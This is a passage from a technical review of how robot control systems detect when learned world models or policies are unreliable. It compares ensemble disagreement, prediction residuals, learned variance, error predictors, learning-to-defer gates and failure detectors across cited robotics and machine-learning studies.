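The drift also made the predicted rewards of plans systematically too high, probably because the well-covered regions were those a trained policy visits when it is doing well. The evidence for the attractor is partly visual, from two-dimensional plots of the latent states, which Berger and colleagues treat as observations rather than proof.

Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, audited several world models, including five predictors that shared a frozen encoder of the kind DINO-WM uses. The task was to control a simulated cheetah. The predictors' disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.678 with the error in the predicted image features when the actions came from a trained policy, but only 0.027, indistinguishable from zero, when the actions were random.

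In a further test on the cheetah, Vakalis found that disagreement had a correlation with prediction error of 0.776 for TD-MPC2, a world model trained with rewards, and 0.417 for LeWorldModel, which learns from images alone. Adding a measure of distance from the training data had slightly improved the ranking for the frozen-encoder models, but it slightly lowered the correlations for these two, to 0.756 and 0.388. Vakalis therefore recommends using disagreement alone by default and retesting any such addition for each new kind of model.

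Vakalis also shows why feature error can be a poor substitute for physical error. In LeWorldModel, the predicted effect of an action on the features as a whole pointed in nearly the right direction, but the part that determined the cheetah's speed was almost at right angles to the true effect and about twice as large. An ensemble could therefore rank feature errors well and still be of little use to a gate that depends on speed.

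In all three studies, disagreement was most informative close to the training data and for short predictions. Their findings on the attractor differ. In Khan and Šiljak's rollouts, disagreement kept rising for 50 steps, although it ranked the errors poorly. In the frozen-encoder models that Vakalis audited, predictions moved towards the training data but did not show the full pattern that would have counted as an attractor. Neither Berger and colleagues nor Vakalis changed the physics, so they did not test the slippery-floor result.

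### Comparing the prediction with what happened

A robot can also check its last prediction against the next image. The *observed residual* is

e_t = ‖z_t − ẑ_t‖

where ẑ_t is the predicted latent state and z_t is the one the encoder computes from the new image. In Khan and Šiljak's tests, the residual rose to 2.08 times its normal value on the slippery floor and to 5.08 times after the shove. As an alarm with a 5% false-alarm rate, it detected 85% of the shoves, compared with 6% for disagreement.

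Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, built a safety filter on the residual. Like the latent safety filters described earlier, it uses a learned value V that is low when failure is near. At every step it does the following:

1. Compute the residual e_t from the new image.
2. Update α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − err_t), where err_t is 1 if the residual exceeded the current radius and 0 otherwise.
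3. Set the new radius to roughly the 1 − α_{t+1} quantile of the residuals so far, up to a fixed maximum.
4. Predict the latent state that the intended action would lead to, and search for the lowest V within the radius around it.
5. Hand control to a safety policy if that lowest value is at or below a threshold.

Step 2 is a form of conformal calibration that keeps adjusting during use. With their settings of α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, a residual outside the radius lowers α_t by 0.04, which tends to widen the radius, and a residual inside it raises α_t by 0.01. These changes balance when one residual in five falls outside.

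Cao and Bansal prove an upper bound on how often the radius is too small. With their settings for a simulated robot arm, the share of steps with too small a radius in a run of T steps is at most 0.2 + 0.1 + 17/T, with 95% probability. The bound is 47% for 100 steps and about 32% for 1,000, so it is loose for short tasks. It limits errors in the radius but does not limit how often accidents happen. Because the maximum radius comes from earlier runs, the proof also requires the new run to be exchangeable with them, and a change in the floor can violate this assumption.

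The first test of the filter used a simulated car that drove through a slippery zone, where it went 1.5 times as fast as in training. The test also ran Seo and colleagues' filter, which uses an ensemble, for comparison. The ensemble members disagreed no more inside the zone than outside it, and their disagreement stayed below the threshold until the car crashed. The residual rose as soon as the car entered the zone, and the new filter steered the car away from the obstacle. This agrees with Khan and Šiljak's result, which came from a different world model.

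The ensemble did better on other tests. When Cao and Bansal altered the timing of the model or the images for a simulated arm, Seo and colleagues' filter had the fewest failures, though it often stalled without finishing the task. On a real arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, both filters prevented many failures when the arm jerked suddenly. The jerk was an unusual action, and the ensemble takes actions as input. When the world model received delayed images, disagreement stayed low, and the best rival filter prevented only half as many failures as the new one.

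The residual, however, is available only after the step, so a planner can't use it to identify which imagined sequence of pushes the model gets wrong. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their method is reactive and doesn't formally guarantee safety. The method also took about 40 milliseconds per step on the real arm, roughly twice as long as the other filters, though this was fast enough for 15 steps per second.

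The residual also includes the model's ordinary errors. In the tomato test, it spiked when the tomato bounced harmlessly around in the dustpan. *How Uncertain Is My Action?* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) shows that a fault can even make the residual smaller, because a weakened motor moves the arm less and small movements are easier to predict. For the weakest faults tested, the size of the residual had an AUROC of only 0.44 to 0.60. Its direction worked better, since a particular fault shifts the latent state in a particular way.

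### Estimating the new rule from recent motion

Recent motion can also show what has changed. Suppose the block leaves the arm at 0.50 m/s and is still moving at 0.35 m/s a tenth of a second later. Friction slows it by μg each second, so

μ = (0.50 − 0.35) / (9.81 × 0.1) ≈ 0.15

The new estimate of μ is half the old value of 0.3. With it, the friction formula correctly predicts a slide of 8.5 cm, so the estimate also corrects the fallback. The block has already slid about half that distance by the time the estimate is ready, but the estimate is available for the next push.

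A network can learn to make such estimates. In *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination*, a 2025 method for contextual world models, an encoder g turns the last K observations and actions into a short code c. A second network f then uses the code to predict the next observation. Training minimises

‖o_{t+1} − f(o_t, a_t, c)‖²

The code reduces this error only if it contains information that the current observation o_t and action a_t do not, such as the level of friction. The training data therefore has to include different levels of friction, which Khan and Šiljak's data lacked.

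Li and colleagues do not train the world model further. They assume that something has distorted the robot's commands, for example by rotating or weakening them, and search for the distortion under which the frozen model best fits recent images. The planner then corrects its commands for that distortion. On the block-pushing task, this raised the success rate from 65.0% to 86.2%, close to the 87.3% without any distortion. On a real arm, one joint was off by 10 degrees, which the joint sensors did not register. The method estimated the offset at 10.1 degrees, and the typical reaching error fell from 36–38 mm to 3.0–5.5 mm.

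The same method helped less on a harder simulated task with a cube, where it raised success from 37.8% to 43.2%, or to 41.0% if the correction started three steps later. It also covers only the distortions its designers included, which do not include a waxed floor.

The robot can make a few test pushes first. In *IMPULSE*, Jin and Chou (2026) had a simulated pusher make three short pushes on blocks that looked alike but differed in friction, bounciness and how hard they were to turn. Using an eight-number summary of the results reduced the error of one-second forecasts by 11.6% to 12.8% on 512 new blocks. The gain was modest and appeared only after the pusher made contact, when the hidden properties began to affect the motion.

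Yan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling to Adapt*, gave a frozen world model up to 256 observed steps from environments with unfamiliar combinations of rules. These steps improved the model's predictions, and helped more after longer pretraining. But better predictions did not always make navigation more successful, partly because of how the planner scored the predicted outcomes.

These methods also have to distinguish a lasting change from a brief disturbance. If someone bumps the block once, a friction estimate from that moment will be wrong for the next push. Zhang and colleagues therefore keep two corrections, both based on recent prediction errors. One reacts quickly and loses half its strength in about three steps, while the other builds up over several steps and persists. In simulation, their model's errors over several steps were 16% to 34% lower than the best competing method's.

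Estimating the rule could also make the spread useful again. Ensemble members that each estimate friction from recent motion should disagree when they have little data and agree more as they get more. Aoyama and colleagues' puck-striking robot already uses an ensemble this way. Khan and Šiljak leave open whether the same approach would restore a useful signal in world models with frozen image encoders.

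## Gates that are trained to decide

An ensemble's spread is fixed once training ends, and engineers use new outcomes only to set the threshold for switching. They can make fuller use of these outcomes by training a gate on the predictor's past errors, on failed runs, or on how well the fallback did on the same inputs. Such a gate can respond to errors that all ensemble members share, if its training examples include them.

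| Design | What goes in | What engineers train | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned variance | The predictor's own input | A second output of the predictor | Expected squared error, including noise |
| Error predictor | The input, often with extra features such as the spread | A second network, on the predictor's errors on held-out data | Expected error |
| Failure classifier | The current state and the intended action | A classifier, on past runs that failed or succeeded | Probability of failure |
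| Learning to defer | The predictor's own input | Predictor and gate together, on outcomes and the fallback's answers | A prediction and a choice between predictor and fallback |

### Learned variance

A network trained with the Gaussian loss outputs a variance that reflects its systematic errors as well as noise, so the variance can also reveal that the model is inadequate. Abbas and colleagues give the example of x + sin(x), which can be described equally well as a straight line plus a disturbance that depends on x.

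The straight-line network for the sliding block is 1.5 cm off at 0.5 m/s and 2.8 cm off at 1 m/s. A variance output fitted to those errors would be about 2 cm² at the first speed and 8 cm² at the second. An ensemble of such networks would have a spread close to zero at both speeds.

Abbas and colleagues compared the two signals in a controlled experiment, first on the curve y = x + sin(4x) + sin(13x) and then in planning. For the curve, they used 5,000 training points between −1 and 2. The networks had three hidden layers of 64 units each, one layer of 2,048 units, or one layer of 64 units. The three-layer network fitted the curve, and an ensemble of ten such networks disagreed strongly only outside the training range, which is what a gate needs.

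The two smaller designs could not fit the whole curve, and the spread of their ensembles did not reliably show where the fit failed. Monte Carlo dropout and randomised prior functions did no better, with or without bootstrap resamples. The learned variance followed the errors within the training range, although it came from a separate network with only 64 hidden units.

The planning task was Acrobot, in which a simulated two-link arm must swing its tip up to a certain height. The model of the arm had one hidden layer of 4, 16, 64 or 128 units. As in STEVE, rollouts of different lengths supplied training targets for a value function. Giving all lengths equal weight could speed up learning compared with a model-free method when the model had 64 or 128 units, but it could ruin learning when the model had only 4 or 16.

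Abbas and colleagues then weighted each target by the variance the model had predicted along the rollout:

w_h = exp(−σ²₁:ₕ/τ) / Σ_j exp(−σ²₁:ⱼ/τ)

Here σ²₁:ₕ is the sum of the predicted variances over the first h steps, and τ, set to 0.1, controls how sharply the weights change with that sum. If two targets have summed variances of 0.1 and 0.3, the first gets about seven times the weight of the second. Over 30 runs, even the models with 4 and 16 units now helped. The arm learned faster than with the model-free method and ended at the same level. With larger models, which were more accurate, long rollouts got more weight.

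Models trained with the Gaussian loss but used without the weights still failed, so the loss was not the reason for the improvement. Replacing the learned variance with the variance across five networks gave similar results early in training, but performance consistently collapsed later. Abbas and colleagues show this collapse for the model with 4 units, and presume that the five networks had converged on similar wrong values.

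The fixed τ may have contributed to the collapse. As the spread shrinks, the weights become nearly equal, so planning becomes unselective again even if the spread still ranks the errors correctly. But the spread also seems to have become worse at ranking them. In an ensemble of 20 four-unit networks with variance outputs, the spread became less correlated with squared error during training, while the learned variance became more correlated with it. The sum of the spread and the learned variance had the highest correlation throughout.

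This is good evidence that an ensemble of networks that are too small needs a second signal. But Abbas and colleagues did not use the combined variance for planning, and the evidence comes from a single task, Acrobot, which has no randomness. In a noisy task, the learned variance would also rise wherever outcomes vary randomly, even if the fallback could not predict them any better.

### What later work found about learned variance

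In *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Talvitie, Shao and colleagues (2024) tested the idea further and found two weaknesses. In their task, an agent walks down a corridor to a prize, and a status light changes in a pattern that the model cannot predict from the current state alone. The light matters only at the prize, but it gave every predicted step a high variance. The weights therefore almost excluded the model, and the agent learned no faster than one without a model.

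Measuring the variance of the value targets instead of the predicted states solved this problem, because the targets hardly depend on the light. The second weakness remained. Two other lights show whether the agent has won, and the model treats them as independent, each with a one-in-three chance of being on, so it gives a win a probability of 1/9. With ten such lights, the probability is 1/59,049.

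The variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p is p(1 − p), so the added lights make the variance almost 6,000 times smaller. The task is unchanged, and the model is still wrong about whether the agent wins. With ten lights and idealised hand-coded models, agents that relied on this variance did worse than the agent without a model. Talvitie and colleagues conclude that the size of a predicted variance is not a reliable sign that a model is inadequate.

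Talvitie and colleagues propose tracking the highest and lowest possible values of each predicted quantity and carrying these bounds through the rollout. This prevented planning failures in all their tests, though the bounds were sometimes so wide that the agent made little use of the model. In Acrobot, with decision trees instead of neural networks, the original one-step variance method of Abbas and colleagues did better than every alternative, and Talvitie and colleagues could not explain why.

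### Predicting the error with a second network

An engineer can also train a second network on the first one's actual errors. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, which stands for direct epistemic uncertainty prediction, describe the procedure:

1. Keep some examples out of the predictor's training.
2. Run the predictor on them and record each error.
3. Train a second network to predict the error from the input.
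4. Subtract an estimate of the noise in the outcome, if one is available.

If blocks pushed at a certain speed slide 1 cm farther than predicted, the second network learns to predict an expected squared error of at least 1 cm² at that speed, even if the ensemble members all make the same prediction. Grouping held-out pushes by speed and averaging their errors is a crude version of the same method.

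Step 3 estimates R_L, the learned predictor's expected loss. The ideal gate compares R_L with R_F, the friction formula's expected loss, which an engineer could estimate by training another network on the formula's errors. Step 4 is then unnecessary, because noise in the outcome adds equally to both losses and doesn't change which is larger.

The error predictor must be trained on held-out examples because a network usually fits its own training data better than new data, so its errors on the training data would teach the predictor to give estimates that are too low. If data are too scarce to set any aside, Lahlou and colleagues repeatedly train temporary predictors on part of the data and record their errors on the rest.

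Another difficulty is that retraining the main predictor makes the error predictor outdated. After a push with a large error is added to the training set, the retrained predictor's error there is usually much smaller, but the error predictor has learned the old value. Lahlou and colleagues therefore give the error predictor extra inputs that change with the training set, such as the density of training data around the input and the variance of an ensemble or similar model. Their tests confirmed that the original input alone was not enough. The ensemble's spread can thus be one input to a gate that learns from examples how closely the spread follows the error.

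In one test, the main network classified CIFAR-10 photographs and then received pictures of house numbers. DEUP's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.426 with the error on these pictures, compared with 0.381 for a deep ensemble. Both methods had an AUROC of 0.933 for recognising house numbers, so DEUP's modest advantage was in ranking the errors. DEUP's training included no house numbers, but Lahlou and colleagues had imitated unfamiliar inputs by leaving whole classes of photographs out of the temporary predictors' training.

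In a further test, models predicted how well pairs of cancer drugs work together. The ensemble consistently underestimated its errors, while DEUP's estimates were the right size. Training DEUP with both extra inputs takes about as much computation as training five networks, so it saves little training computation compared with an ensemble.

### Classifying past failures

A failure classifier learns from past runs labelled as failures or successes. It takes the current state and intended action and estimates the probability that the run will fail. Some monitors for robot arms, such as SAFE, follow this design.

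*Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026) compared a failure classifier with ensemble disagreement in a simulated arena, where a robot with a laser scanner had to reach a goal among eight fixed and four moving obstacles. The robot's planner compared 50 candidate routes and penalized them either for disagreement among three networks or for the classifier's predicted probability of a collision. The planner did not use either signal to switch to a fallback.

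Without a penalty, 26% of runs ended in a collision. The strongest penalty on disagreement raised this to 34%, while the classifier lowered it to 14%. Each setting had 200 runs, so the rise from 52 to 68 collisions could be partly chance, but the gap between 34% and 14% is much too large to be explained by chance.

Disagreement among the networks correlated only weakly (0.11) with closeness to an obstacle. Near moving obstacles, the correlation was slightly negative, because the networks could predict an obstacle's motion well once the scanner had detected it. A penalty on disagreement therefore favours predictable routes, including some that pass close to obstacles.

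The comparison is a little unfair to disagreement, which is meant to reveal prediction errors. A model can correctly predict that a bad route will end in a collision. The classifier's target is therefore more relevant to a gate that should prevent accidents. Simply penalising routes by the shortest distance to any obstacle, calculated from the obstacles' current positions, did better than both methods and reduced collisions to 1%. Wang also notes that penalties on uncertainty behave more sensibly when the robot can observe everything relevant and the costs change smoothly.

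### Learning to defer

The designs so far judge the learned predictor without considering the fallback. In *learning to defer*, the training data also contain the fallback's answer to each example. If e_L and e_F are the two squared errors on a push and c is the cost of calling the fallback, the *deferral loss* is

e_L if the gate keeps the learned predictor

e_F + c if the gate uses the fallback

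Suppose the ensemble predicts 2.1 cm, the formula gives 2.8 cm and the block slides 3.1 cm. The deferral loss is 1.0 cm² if the gate keeps the learned predictor and 0.09 cm² plus c if it switches. Averaged over all possible outcomes for input x, these losses are R_L(x) and R_F(x) + c. The gate with the lowest average deferral loss is therefore the ideal gate.

Training cannot minimise this loss directly. A small change in the gate's weights usually changes no decisions and occasionally flips one, so the loss is flat with sudden jumps and gives training no direction. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) calls the problem computationally intractable for most kinds of model. Researchers therefore minimise a smooth substitute that has its minimum in the same place.

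Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Regression with Multi-Expert Deferral*, derive substitutes for predicting quantities such as distances. Let q be the gate's probability of using the fallback. With one fallback and a logistic loss, their substitute becomes

e_L × log(1/q) + (e_F + c) × log(1/(1 − q))

A large e_L pushes q up, and a large e_F pushes it down. The average over many similar pushes is lowest at

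q = R_L / (R_L + R_F + c)

q exceeds one half exactly when R_L is greater than R_F + c. If R_L is 0.27 cm², R_F is 0.30 cm² and c = 0, then q is 0.47, so the gate keeps the learned predictor.

For classification, *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) adds "defer" as an extra class. Training rewards the correct class on every example, and also rewards "defer" whenever the expert was right. Suppose the block has a 70% chance of staying on the table and a 30% chance of falling, and a person would judge such cases correctly 90% of the time. The ideal outputs are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, each divided by their total of 1.9, which gives 0.37 for "stays", 0.16 for "falls" and 0.47 for "defer". The system asks the person because "defer" has the highest output.

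Training the predictor and gate together lets the predictor specialise. If the gate sends every push above 0.5 m/s to the formula, the straight-line network has to fit only the slower ones, and its largest error falls from 2.8 cm to 0.7 cm. A line fitted to all speeds in advance would use much of its limited flexibility on pushes that the formula handles. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) analyses the performance lost by training the two in stages. Its theorem covers the worst case, but an experiment on CIFAR-10 suggests that the loss isn't limited to that case.

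The measured benefit of joint training depends on the amount of data. Mozannar and Sontag simulated an expert who was perfect on some CIFAR-10 classes and chose at random on the others. They compared joint training with training two separate networks, one to classify images and one to predict whether the expert would be right. Joint training was about one percentage point more accurate on average. With only 2,000 training images and an expert on five classes, it reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for the separate networks.

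They also used real people's labels, which covered only 5,000 of the images available for training. A network trained on these labels estimated where people would be wrong on the remaining 50,000. The joint system was right on 96.3% of test images, the separate networks on 95.1%, and an average person alone on 95.2%. However, the joint system asked the person about 48% of the images, while the separate networks asked about 21%. The loss did not penalize asking, and a penalty could have changed which system looked better.

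Many engineers cannot retrain the predictor. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) covers this case with a two-stage method that trains the gate using the fixed predictor's results. The gate still accounts for the fallback, but the predictor can no longer specialise.

### Coverage scores

A coverage score measures how far an input is from the training data, so it needs no examples of errors or failures. The factor that fades out the neural correction in the table-tennis model is one such score. Das, Umlauft and colleagues (2020) train a network output to provide another such score in *Deep Learning based Uncertainty Decomposition for Real-time Control*.

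One method trains a network output to distinguish training inputs from random points scattered around them. For inputs of d numbers, it generates about 2d + 1 random points around each training input. It then replaces the points closest to the data with real training inputs, labels those 0, and labels the remaining random points 1. After training, the output gives a number between 0 and 1 for any new input. Computing this number adds little to the network's running time, so the method suits controllers that run nearly a thousand times a second.

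A coverage score relies on the assumption that unfamiliar inputs lead to errors. It is high for a red block even if the network still predicts the distance correctly, and stays low on a floor that looks the same after waxing. Unlike the spread, it doesn't depend on whether the ensemble members extrapolate differently.

### When a plain threshold is enough

A learned gate is not always worth the extra data. Jitkrittum and colleagues tested this on cascades, in which a small classifier passes some images to a second, larger one. Their learned gate was a small network that received only the first classifier's probabilities. Its training target was 1 if only the second classifier was right, −1 if only the first was, and 0 otherwise. They compared this gate with a threshold on the first classifier's highest probability.

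When Jitkrittum and colleagues trained both classifiers on all the ImageNet photographs, the threshold did about as well as the learned gate. They then trained the second classifier on all the dog photographs but only 4% or 2% of the others. The threshold sent the second classifier many photographs that it was bad at classifying, while the learned gate sent it mostly dogs and made the whole system more accurate. The friction formula would likewise be a specialist if the robot worked on several floors and someone had measured the friction coefficient on only one.

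The learned gate also did better than the threshold in two other situations. In the first, some classes had random training labels, so neither classifier could do well on them. The threshold kept sending images from those classes to the larger classifier, but the learned gate stopped doing so. In the second, half or more of the classes had only 50 training images each instead of 500. The larger classifier did better on these rare classes, and the gate learned to send their images to it.

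Training a gate cannot help much if the second model's errors follow no pattern that the gate could detect. The best estimate of the second model's accuracy is then a constant, so the gate's rule reduces to a threshold on the first model's confidence. Later theory, including work by Mao and colleagues, covers several fallbacks with different costs, where a single threshold is no longer enough.

These results support trying a threshold first, but they concern a classifier's confidence rather than ensemble spread. Confidence can be low on an ambiguous image even when all the ensemble's members agree, so a threshold on spread needs its own check against recorded errors.

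### Where learned gates fail

Failures may be too rare for a gate to learn from. In Wang's arena, a collision ends the run, so each run provides at most one example. Collecting 100 examples takes about 385 runs at a collision rate of 26%, and 10,000 runs at 1%. If the examples are few or irregular, the gate may memorise them. In one of Jitkrittum and colleagues' tests, the second classifier had trained on 8% of the non-dog photographs, which made its advantage harder to predict. The learned gate fitted its training data well but did poorly on new images, even though it was small, with two hidden layers of 64 and 16 units.

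A learned gate also extrapolates on unfamiliar inputs. An error predictor trained on pushes up to 0.4 m/s has no examples at 1 m/s, so its training doesn't ensure that it will predict a high error there. An ensemble or a coverage score can be more useful for such inputs, and leaving out classes during training, as DEUP does, also helps. In the regression test by Abbas and colleagues, the learned variance reflected errors inside the training range, while the ensemble of larger networks showed its uncertainty outside that range.

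A gate can also become outdated, because a new version of the predictor or the fallback makes different errors. Suppose an engineer trains a deferral gate while the formula uses the correct friction coefficient, and someone then waxes the floor. The formula's squared error at 0.5 m/s rises from zero to about 18 cm², but the gate still sends it the same pushes. With separate error predictors for the network and the formula, the engineer could at least replace one without retraining the other. A retrained ensemble produces a new spread automatically, though its threshold needs rechecking.

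Finally, a gate that uses the same features as the predictor may miss the same things. A variance output can respond only to information that reaches the network's last layers. If an image encoder discards the block's motion, no gate that relies on that encoder can use the motion to detect the wax. Sometimes the features contain information that the predictor doesn't use. Khan and Šiljak's small classifier, for example, recognised the slippery floor from the ensemble's own input. But it had been trained on frames from that floor, so an engineer would have to anticipate the condition and record examples of it.

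The compute requirements below are for one decision and exclude any work the fallback does. In Wang's arena, a run took 1.0 seconds of computation without a penalty, 1.1 with the failure classifier and 1.4 with the three-member ensemble.

| Gate | Data needed beyond the predictor's training set | Running cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble spread | None for the spread; recorded outcomes to check the threshold | One pass through every member | Misses errors that all members share |
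| Learned variance | None for the variance; recorded outcomes to check the threshold | One extra output or small network | Switches because of noise that the fallback cannot predict either |
| Error predictor | Held-out examples with outcomes | One extra network, plus any density or spread inputs | Gives outdated estimates after the predictor changes |
| Failure classifier | Many runs, including enough failures | One small network | Misses kinds of failure absent from its examples |
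| Learning to defer | The fallback's answers to examples with known outcomes | One extra output or small network | Keeps sending inputs to a fallback that has become worse |
| Coverage score | None for the score; recorded outcomes to check the threshold | One extra output or a distance calculation | Flags harmless novelty and misses changes that inputs do not show |

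## Robots that hand over control: ensemble gates and trained gates compared

Imitation learning is well suited to comparing these gates because its training already includes an expert that can take over. A policy called the *novice* learns to copy the actions of the *expert*, which may be a person or a proven controller. If the novice learns only from runs the expert controlled, a small mistake can take it into situations the expert never visited, where it makes larger mistakes.

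A method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, lets the novice act during training:

1. Train the novice on the expert's runs.
2. Run the robot, with a gate that chooses between the novice's action and the expert's at each step.
3. Record what the expert would do in every situation, whichever of them was in control.
4. Add these records to the training set, retrain the novice and return to step 2.

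In the original version, the gate chooses at random whether the expert or the novice acts, with the expert's probability falling from round to round. This exposes the novice to its own mistakes, but the choice doesn't depend on how dangerous the situation is.

### SafeDAgger and EnsembleDAgger

SafeDAgger, which Zhang and Cho proposed in 2016 for self-driving cars, replaces the coin with a comparison. In its ideal form, the novice acts only if

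‖a_novice − a_expert‖² ≤ τ

This rule needs the expert's action at every step, which is a problem if the expert is a person with limited time. SafeDAgger therefore trains a classifier to predict whether the novice is about to deviate from the expert. The classifier is a trained gate, but it is trained on deviations, which don't necessarily lead to accidents.

Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, argue that no single τ suits every situation. A robot pushing a block across the middle of a table can deviate a good deal from the expert's push without harm, but the same deviation near the edge may send the block over. Their method makes the novice an ensemble and adds a second condition. The novice acts only if

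‖ā_novice − a_expert‖² ≤ τ and s² ≤ χ

Here ā_novice is the members' average action and s² is the variance of their actions. Menda and colleagues call the first condition the discrepancy rule and the second the doubt rule. The doubt rule assumes that experts usually avoid danger, so a situation unlike those in the expert's runs is more likely to be dangerous.

They first tested the two rules separately, using an ensemble of ten networks, on a simulated pendulum that a controller has to balance upright. In each round they set χ and τ so that both rules let the novice act in the same share of all possible states. These states lay close to the ones with recorded expert actions under the doubt rule but were scattered under the discrepancy rule, because the novice's action sometimes happened to match the expert's, often in dangerous states.

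In a second pendulum experiment, Menda and colleagues kept the thresholds fixed for six rounds and repeated the whole procedure 30 times. The doubt rule had no failures and trained the better novice. The discrepancy rule had some failures at both values of τ, and the stricter value reduced them but slowed learning. However, the doubt rule was set more strictly, since the discrepancy rule let the novice act in many times more states. The first experiment avoids that problem, but its evidence is mostly visual.

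The third test used the half-cheetah, the simulated running robot, with five networks instead of ten to save time. Menda and colleagues tried five thresholds for each rule and measured the score of the novice alone and the joint score of the novice and expert. The joint score stood in for safety because this task has no definition of an accident. For the same loss in joint score, the doubt rule trained a better novice. Using both rules together always raised the joint score, but it improved the novice in only one of the five settings, and only slightly.

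In all three experiments, the rival rule used the expert's true action. SafeDAgger's trained classifier, which only approximates that rule, was not tested. The results therefore suggest that deviation from the expert is a poor measure of danger, at least on these two tasks, but they don't show that an ensemble beats a trained gate. A classifier trained on blocks that fell off the table would have a different target, and could learn that the edge matters more than the middle.

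The doubt rule can miss a danger that is common in the training data. If the goal lies at the table's edge, the expert has to push the block there in every run, so the ensemble has plenty of data for this dangerous situation and its members' predictions agree. Menda and colleagues acknowledge this problem but do not solve it.

### Adding a trained estimate of risk

ThriftyDAgger (Hoque et al., 2021) handles the table's edge by combining an ensemble with a trained gate. The ensemble's spread measures how unfamiliar a situation is. A separate network, trained on the outcomes of earlier runs, estimates the probability that the robot will complete the task from there. The robot calls the person if the spread is high or the estimated probability is low, so it can get help at the edge even when all the ensemble members agree. The engineer chooses the share of time the person should be in control,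 and the method uses the scores so far to set thresholds that match it.

The members of an ensemble can also be risk estimators. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2018) trains an ensemble to predict the probability that a candidate movement will end in a collision with a pedestrian. It combines bootstrap resampling with dropout to measure how much the predictions vary, and its planner avoids movements with a high predicted probability or a high variance. In simulation, the robot was more cautious around pedestrians who moved in unfamiliar ways than a robot that ignored the variance. This design predicts collisions directly, as a trained gate does, and still reacts to unfamiliar inputs. However, it needs examples of collisions, and it changes the robot's route instead of handing over control.

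A more recent handover gate needs neither an ensemble nor examples of failure. In *EQC* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026), a single policy starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a short sequence of movements, guided by a learned function called the energy. The expert's demonstrations determine how the energy should change during this refinement. If the change strays too far from this pattern at several consecutive checks, the expert takes over, and the recovery becomes training data for the next round.

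### Failure detectors for vision-language-action policies

Vision-language-action policies take camera images and a written instruction as input and output robot movements. They build on large networks pretrained on images and text, so training five of them takes a lot of compute, and most monitors for them work with a single policy.

Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, trained a failure detector on a policy's internal features, the numbers in its last layer before it produces an action. The detector has only one or two layers. It learns from successful and failed runs, each labeled only as a whole, so nobody has to mark when a run went wrong. A plot showed that when one policy was failing, its features moved into the same region whatever the task, which suggested why the detector might work on new tasks.

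Gu and colleagues tested the detector on tasks it had not been trained on and compared it with more than a dozen other scores. One was the variance of ten actions sampled from the policy for the same input. The best distance score was the distance from the current features to those of earlier successful runs, minus the distance to those of failed runs, so it used examples of failure as well, unlike a pure coverage score. The table gives the AUROC on the unseen tasks.

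| Policy and simulator | Trained detector | Variance of ten sampled actions | Best distance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.735 | 0.654 | 0.695 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.804 | 0.745 | 0.846 |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.733 | 0.752 | 0.703 |
| π0, SimplerEnv | 0.848 | 0.679 | 0.713 |
| Average | 0.780 | 0.708 | 0.739 |

The trained detector had the highest average, but much of its lead came from SimplerEnv. Without SimplerEnv, its average is 0.757, against 0.748 for the distance score and 0.717 for the sampled actions. It also added the least delay, less than a millisecond per decision, while sampling ten actions made π0 about 1.5 times slower and π0-FAST 2.2 times slower.

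*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) found a much larger gap when comparing signals within failed runs. Blocking part of the camera's view cut OpenVLA's success rate from 57% to 17%. A simple detector trained on one layer of the policy identified the steps just before a failure with an AUROC of 0.972, while disagreement between actions scored 0.496, about the same as chance. But the detector's average precision was only 0.352, and it gave more than three separate warnings per undisturbed run. Its AUROC fell to 0.689 when the camera shook instead, a disturbance it had not been trained on.

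### Why sampled actions are not an ensemble

Ten actions sampled from one policy come from the same weights, so their variance reflects the spread of that policy's action distribution, not the variation between separately trained policies.

Suppose half of the demonstrators pushed the block from a point 10 cm to its left and half from a point 10 cm to its right, and both ways work. A policy that has learned this well will sample both points equally often, so its samples will have a variance of 100 cm² even though it is making no error. A second policy trained separately on the same demonstrations would learn the same mixture, so the two policies' distributions would match.

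The reverse can happen in an unfamiliar scene, where one policy may propose nearly the same wrong push every time while a separately trained policy proposes a different one. The altered copies that Lee and Har compared are an intermediate case, because the alterations change the network itself but all the copies share the errors of one training run.

The comparison by Gu and colleagues is therefore good evidence that a trained detector works better than a signal based on sampled actions. It does not show how the detector would compare with an ensemble, because they did not test separately trained policies.

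### An alarm with two conditions

FIPER, a method by Römer and colleagues, avoids the problem with left and right pushes by sorting sampled actions into bins and measuring their entropy instead of their variance. Two tight clusters fill two bins, which gives an entropy of 1 bit however far apart the clusters are. Samples scattered evenly over eight bins of 1 cm each have an entropy of 3 bits but a variance of only about 5 cm². Entropy therefore ranks the scattered samples as more uncertain than the two clusters, while variance reverses that order if the clusters are far enough apart.

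FIPER's other signal is *random network distillation*, which measures how unfamiliar the camera images are. It uses two networks that take the policy's image features as input. The first has fixed random weights, and the second learns to reproduce the first one's outputs on successful runs. The two outputs are close for images like those in the successful runs and usually differ more for other images.

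The alarm goes off only if both signals, each summed over a short window, exceed their thresholds. An unfamiliar image alone may be harmless, and a policy's actions can be briefly uncertain in a run that succeeds. If each signal alone would interrupt 10% of successful runs and miss 20% of failures, independently of the other, requiring both would interrupt only 1% of successful runs but miss 36% of failures. ThriftyDAgger, which calls the person if either signal is high, would here interrupt 19% of successful runs and miss 4% of failures. The better choice depends on whether a needless handover or a missed failure is worse.

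### How much of the score is elapsed time

Tests of such alarms are often biased in favour of every detector because failed runs last longer than successful ones. A successful run ends when the robot completes the task, but a failed run continues until time runs out, which gives a detector more chances to raise an alarm.

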